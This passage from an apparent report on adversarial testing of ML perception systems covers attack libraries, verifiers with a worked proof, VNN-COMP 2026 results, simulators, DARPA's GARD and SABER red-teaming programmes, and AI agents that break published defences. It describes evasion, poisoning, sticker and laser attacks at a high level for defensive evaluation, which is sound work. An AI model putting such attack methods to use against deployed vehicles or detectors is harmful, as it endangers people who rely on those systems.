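A study of a deployed product also supports testing complete systems. Evtimov and colleagues had full access to the product, and the vulnerabilities they found were often in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate did not remove these vulnerabilities, and testing each model by itself would probably have missed them.

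## Tools for finding failures before deployment

Practitioners and reviewers both ask for better ways to test a product before release, but more testing alone can't show that the product is secure. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, point out that an engineer who finds n harmful inputs knows only that at least n exist, and would need to know that at most n exist to call the product secure. For example, a model may withstand the fast gradient sign method but still fail against a slower search that takes many steps.

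They urged researchers to build more tools for verification, which means producing a compelling argument that a system will not misbehave under a broad range of circumstances. They hoped such tools would eventually give defenders a lasting advantage, but noted that the verifiers of the time covered every input only within a set distance of one particular input. An attacker may find a harmful change outside that distance, and a proof about one picture doesn't cover the next picture the camera takes. Verification therefore misses kinds of change that nobody wrote into the property being proved, just as testing misses attacks that nobody tried.

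### Attack libraries and test harnesses

An attack library is a collection of ready-made attacks. A developer gives it a trained model, labelled test inputs and a perturbation budget. The library searches for a harmful perturbation of each input and returns the altered inputs, which the developer can use to calculate robust accuracy. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot created a library called CleverHans because a high score against a home-made attack may mean only that the attack was badly written. Two teams that use the same version of a library can also compare their results.

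The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) covers more kinds of attack: evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference (DARPA, 2021). Attackers use extraction to copy a model by studying its outputs, and inference to work out facts about its training data.

With a library, the developer chooses which attacks to run, on which data and against which version of the model. An evaluation harness takes a description of the whole experiment, including those choices, then runs it and keeps the results, so that another team can repeat the run or change one part of it. DARPA's harness, Armory, uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology offers a similar testbed called Dioptra. The Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) supplies Python libraries for testing vision models, with common interfaces that let a tester swap one model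 or attack for another.

Libraries and harnesses run only the attacks that somebody has programmed. This is a serious limitation, because when Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences in 2020, no single strategy worked on all of them.

The web page for DARPA's GARD, a programme that funded much of this software, lists two resources that help a little. One is a Google collection of "test dummies", each representing a common idea for a defence. The other, APRICOT, is a data set for studying how well printed adversarial patches work against object detectors in the real world.

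### A proof by hand

A verifier takes a network, a range for each input and a condition on the output. It returns a proof that the condition always holds, an input that breaks it, or no answer if time runs out. The leading verifiers propagate bounds, meaning they calculate how far each layer's values can move when the inputs move within their ranges.

Suppose a tiny network receives two readings, x₁ and x₂, and has two neurons:

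$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad s=h_1-h_2.$$

The network reports an obstacle when s is positive. The readings are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, so s = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. An attacker may change each reading by up to 0.3, and the developer wants to prove that no such change can stop the network from reporting the obstacle.

The quickest method keeps only the lowest and highest value at each step. Here x₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.8. Their sum therefore lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and their difference between −0.1 and 1.1. That puts h₁ between 0.9 and 2.1 and h₂ between 0 and 1.1, so the lower bound on s is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, and the proof fails. But s can't actually reach −0.2, because h₁ reaches its minimum only when x₁ is 0.7 and h₂ reaches its maximum only when x₁ is 1.3.

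A better method carries formulas forward instead of numbers. Since the sum never becomes negative, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The second neuron bends at zero, but over this range it never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

$$h_2\le \tfrac{11}{12}\,(x_1-x_2+0.1).$$

Subtracting this line from h₁ gives

$$s\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{12}x_1+\tfrac{23}{12}x_2-\tfrac{11}{120}\ \ge\ 0.35,$$

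with the last step using the lowest values, x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2. The score stays positive, so no permitted change can hide the obstacle.

Splitting the problem at the bend gives the exact answer. If x₁ is at least x₂, then s = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. Otherwise h₂ is zero and s = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. The true minimum is therefore 0.4. Splitting takes a lot of computation in a large network because each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could produce about 10¹⁵ cases.

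If the attacker could change each reading by 0.6, the verifier would find a counterexample instead. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.1, the score is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so the system no longer detects the obstacle.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers did on 3,373 problems in the main track. A verifier earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting, as in the example, and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples.

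That percentage makes verification look easier than it is for camera-based systems, because nearly a third of the problems concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. The results below give a better idea of what is hard.

| Task | Networks | What may change | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 300 neurons each | Five flight readings | 186 of 186 |
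| Generated pictures of a vehicle ahead | 0.5 to 68 million parameters | Five numbers that control the picture | 20 of 21 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | All 3,072 colour values | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to be provable | Six, each with seven layers | Every colour value, by 1, 2 or 8 out of 255 | 38 of 60 |

When researchers first checked ACAS Xu, single properties took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 checks within about two minutes each. In the generated-picture task, one network draws a camera picture from a chosen distance and four random numbers, and a second estimates the distance from the picture. This task shows that a network with millions of parameters can be manageable if only a few inputs vary. A proof covers every picture the first network can draw within a range of scenes,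 which is closer to what a car maker wants than a range of pixel values. It doesn't cover other pictures of those scenes, however, and 12 of the 20 solved problems had counterexamples rather than proofs.

The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the 100-class photograph task and left out pictures that a simple method could verify, so the 80% applies to harder ones. The competition also included 18 problems on VGGNet16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those problems allowed only one pixel to change.

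Proofs also take a lot of computing. Across six classifiers trained to be provable, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 checks unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. Those checks alone took nearly 35 days of computing. One of the classifiers gets 57.19% of CIFAR-10 pictures right, and α,β-CROWN proved 35.49% of the pictures safe against pixel-value changes of up to 8 out of 255.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, then attempts proofs with two kinds of bound propagation, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. A developer who mainly wants to find failures can therefore rely largely on an old, simple search and use more complex methods when it finds nothing.

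Verifiers can have bugs too. NeuralSAT came fourth but gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Rounding is another difficulty, because the mathematics assumes exact numbers but the computer running the network uses rounded ones. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

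### Stickers and lasers in the language of pixels

A verifier can, in principle, check a classifier against a sticker if the developer lets every colour value in one square of the picture range from 0 to 255 and holds the rest fixed. But a 20 by 20 pixel square can sit in 286,281 places in a 640 by 480 picture. If each place took 100 seconds, the time limit for the 100-class photographs, checking one picture against one size of sticker could take eleven months. The patch certificates described earlier avoid this by changing the classifier so that a patch can affect only a few of its votes.

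Laser attacks are harder to express as a verification problem, because a verifier expects a fixed list of inputs that each vary within a range. A false return can move a LiDAR point from 15 metres to 8, and an attacker can also add or delete points. The pulsed light that darkened phone pictures acted through the software that merges exposures, which runs before the network receives any input. Somebody would have to measure how the sensor and its software respond before a developer could add them to the problem as extra layers.

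One benchmark in the competition, MetaRoom, does describe a physical change. It tests whether an indoor object classifier's output stays the same when the camera moves. The camera can move by up to about a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 40 km/h covers in about a millionth of a second.

### Simulators and chains of models

A driving simulator takes in a virtual scene, the vehicle's software and an attack, and calculates each sensor's output at every step of a closed-loop test. It records collisions, needless stops and near misses, which a library that works on single images cannot measure.

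Choi and colleagues mention two programs, AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz, that automatically generate scenarios to find ones that make driving software break safety rules. Combining this kind of search with sensor attacks would be useful, but it would need the realistic sensor physics that CARLA lacks.

Leaving sensor physics out of a simulator can reverse a test result. Suppose a simulator places false LiDAR points 15 metres ahead and the software brakes. The tester records a successful attack, but on a real sensor with randomised timing, the same points might scatter and form no object. A simulator can also miss an attack that would work on a real vehicle, if its camera has none of the flaws that an attacker would use.

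CP-ATK works at a higher level and does not simulate sensors. A tester describes the vehicle's states, the probability of each normal action and the chance that each deception works. The program returns the best deception for every state and a value for each choice, so the tester can see how much worse the alternatives are.

This could help a developer decide what to fix. In the earlier example, where an attacker wants to stop a car, the fastest route went through parking and took 4.44 steps on average. Cutting the success rate of the second deception on that route from 90% to 10% would raise the attacker's best average to 11.25 steps. Choi and colleagues leave open how to redesign the states to make attacks harder, and they promise to release the code after publication.

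### One pedestrian detector and all the tools

Suppose a company builds a driverless tractor that moves trailers around a freight yard. One network detects pedestrians in the camera image, a tracker combines those detections with the ones from LiDAR, and a second, small network sets how hard the tractor brakes.

The company starts with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and 1,000 pictures of pedestrians. Its detector finds 960 pedestrians in the untouched pictures and 20 under attack. After adversarial training, it finds 900 in the untouched pictures and 600 under attack. The company cannot tell how many of those 600 the detector would still find under a better attack.

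A verifier could settle some of them, but detectors are harder to verify than classifiers because they output many boxes. The competition's detection task uses a cut-down network and counts a detector as safe if at least one box still locates the object. Its pictures are 52 by 52 pixels, while the tractor's camera produces pictures with over a hundred times as many pixels. The braking network is a better candidate for verification because, like ACAS Xu, it has only a few inputs, such as speed and distance.

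The simulator shows how long an attack must last. Travelling at 5 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the tractor needs 3.1 metres to stop. If it can detect a pedestrian from 30 metres, an attacker has to hide the pedestrian for 5.4 seconds, or about 54 frames at ten frames a second. An attack that works in only half the frames would give the tracker many chances to find the pedestrian, unless it works in all the frames that matter.

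| Tool | What the company learns | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Attack library | Pictures in which a known attack hides someone | Better attacks, and changes made before the picture is digital |
| Harness | Whether a software update made things worse | Attacks that nobody has added |
| Verifier | Whether the braking network is safe at every speed and distance | The full detector, and false distances from the LiDAR |
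| Simulator | How long an attack must last to cause a collision | Differences between the real and simulated sensors |
| CP-ATK | Which deception to make harder first | Whether the success rates that the company entered are right |

By this point, nobody has aimed light, heat, sound or radio waves at the tractor. The company doesn't know whether the tractor's camera darkens under pulsed light, whether its LiDAR rejects pulses from other sources, or what the tractor does when two such effects occur together. To find out, the company would have to attack the real tractor while it drives around a closed site.

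### GARD and SABER

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme produced Armory, developed ART further and funded new defences. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. DARPA transferred some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and released open-source versions publicly.

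The next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), attacks complete vehicles. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) justifies this approach on the grounds that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings, so their results may not carry over to military operations. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who runs SABER, complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing has been "overly focused on the model".

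In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for prospective contractors, Bastian (2025) describes the plan for a 24-month programme. A red team will combine physical objects, adversarial AI, computer intrusion and electronic warfare, which disrupts or deceives radio and other signals. His diagram of a system marks eight places to attack, including the surroundings, the sensors, the stored training data and the model. The red team will spend nine months trying to slow down a driverless ground vehicle, then nine months trying to stop a drone from completing its mission.

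DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes test conditions that most academic studies lack. The red team must consider several sensors at once. Its access will range from full knowledge of the system to almost none, and each field event will last at least a week. The programme does not cover improving the vehicles' defences, but their developers will receive feedback.

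Bastian measures the red team's effectiveness by

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C},$$

where P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack on a normalised scale, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. The aim is to raise R by 10%, then 20% and finally 40% above the level in the first experiment.

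The formula is flawed because R can rise even when an attack does no more harm. Suppose the weights are equal, an attack slows the vehicle to 80% of its normal speed, and time (T) and cost (C) both start at 1. If the team later cuts T and C to 0.6 each, R rises by 40%, though the vehicle is no slower than before. For the drone, the slides use the mission failure rate in place of performance under attack. Taken literally, this would lower R when attacks succeeded more often, so Bastian presumably means the mission success rate under attack.

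The design also makes the programme's main hypothesis hard to test. Bastian proposes that a red team with the new techniques and tools will assess systems more effectively than one without them, but the targets measure the team against its own performance a few months earlier. A team that spends nine months attacking one vehicle would probably improve with the old tools too. A second team with the same time and vehicle but only existing tools would show how much the new ones add.

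SABER has no public results yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the programme started with these contracts, the drone exercises will not begin until 2027. Outsiders may learn little even then, because much of the work is secret and DARPA must approve any publication.

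### AI agents as testers

Adaptive attacks take skilled people a long time to design, so an AI agent that could do the work would help. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave agents the code of published defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research projects, whose code is much messier. Another broke 54% and 21%, respectively.

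Those scores are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The verification competition provides newer evidence on a related task. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built its second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers from it in the main track.

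Building a verifier and breaking a defence both give an agent a result that a computer can check. For example, a computer can check whether an adversarial example changes the model's answer within the allowed perturbation, so an agent can try thousands of ideas without asking anyone. Bastian wants something similar for SABER, an agent that studies a system's design and recommends which attacks to try. Equipment will probably be the limit, because an agent can test a change to a picture in a fraction of a second but has to wait for somebody to drive a vehicle past a laser for a physical test.

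### Better sensors, ordinary engineering and tools that already exist

Some attacks described earlier have remedies that need no new testing tools. An infrared filter blocks every infrared pattern, including untested ones. Better equalisation in thermal cameras nearly removed the effect of a heat lamp. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot mention that a car can fall back on a map of known stop signs when its camera misreads one. They also suggest rejecting pictures that no real camera could produce, such as those with too sharp a contrast between neighbouring pixels, though they doubt that such checks offer broad protection.

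These remedies are often better than a more robust model, because they remove the false signal or limit the harm it can do. But the thermal camera was fixed after researchers pointed a heat lamp at it. Sensor makers seldom look for unintended responses, so somebody has to test the hardware before it can be improved.

The case for using existing tools more widely is stronger. ART and Armory are free, yet few of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020 knew enough to use such tools. Verifiers are also becoming easier to access. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to run the winning verifier from MATLAB, a program many of them already use. A company that has never attacked its own model would probably learn more from a week with a free library than from any tool now in development.

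Bastian's slides state that red teams lack adequate techniques and tools for testing military systems in operation. He was inviting proposals for a programme to create them, so he had a reason to describe the gap as wide. DARPA's *SABER* also acknowledges that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so it is unclear how much the missing tools would find. Still, his claim fits the yard tractor, since none of the existing tools could attack its sensors while it was moving. New tools are needed most for this kind of attack, and much less for attacks on digital pictures.

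### What law and standards require

Few rules require any of these tests by name. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses and mentions inputs designed to make a model err, but it does not prescribe a test. The act excludes military systems and leaves road vehicles mostly to separate approval rules. UN Regulation No. 155, which many countries apply, requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks and test their protections before selling a new type of vehicle, but it sets no procedure for attacking a perception model. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards.

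The industry standard ISO 21448 covers sensors and software that perform inadequately even though nothing has broken, but it excludes deliberate attacks. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cybersecurity. A safety team following the first and a security team following the second could easily both overlook a sticker that fools a working camera without any break-in.
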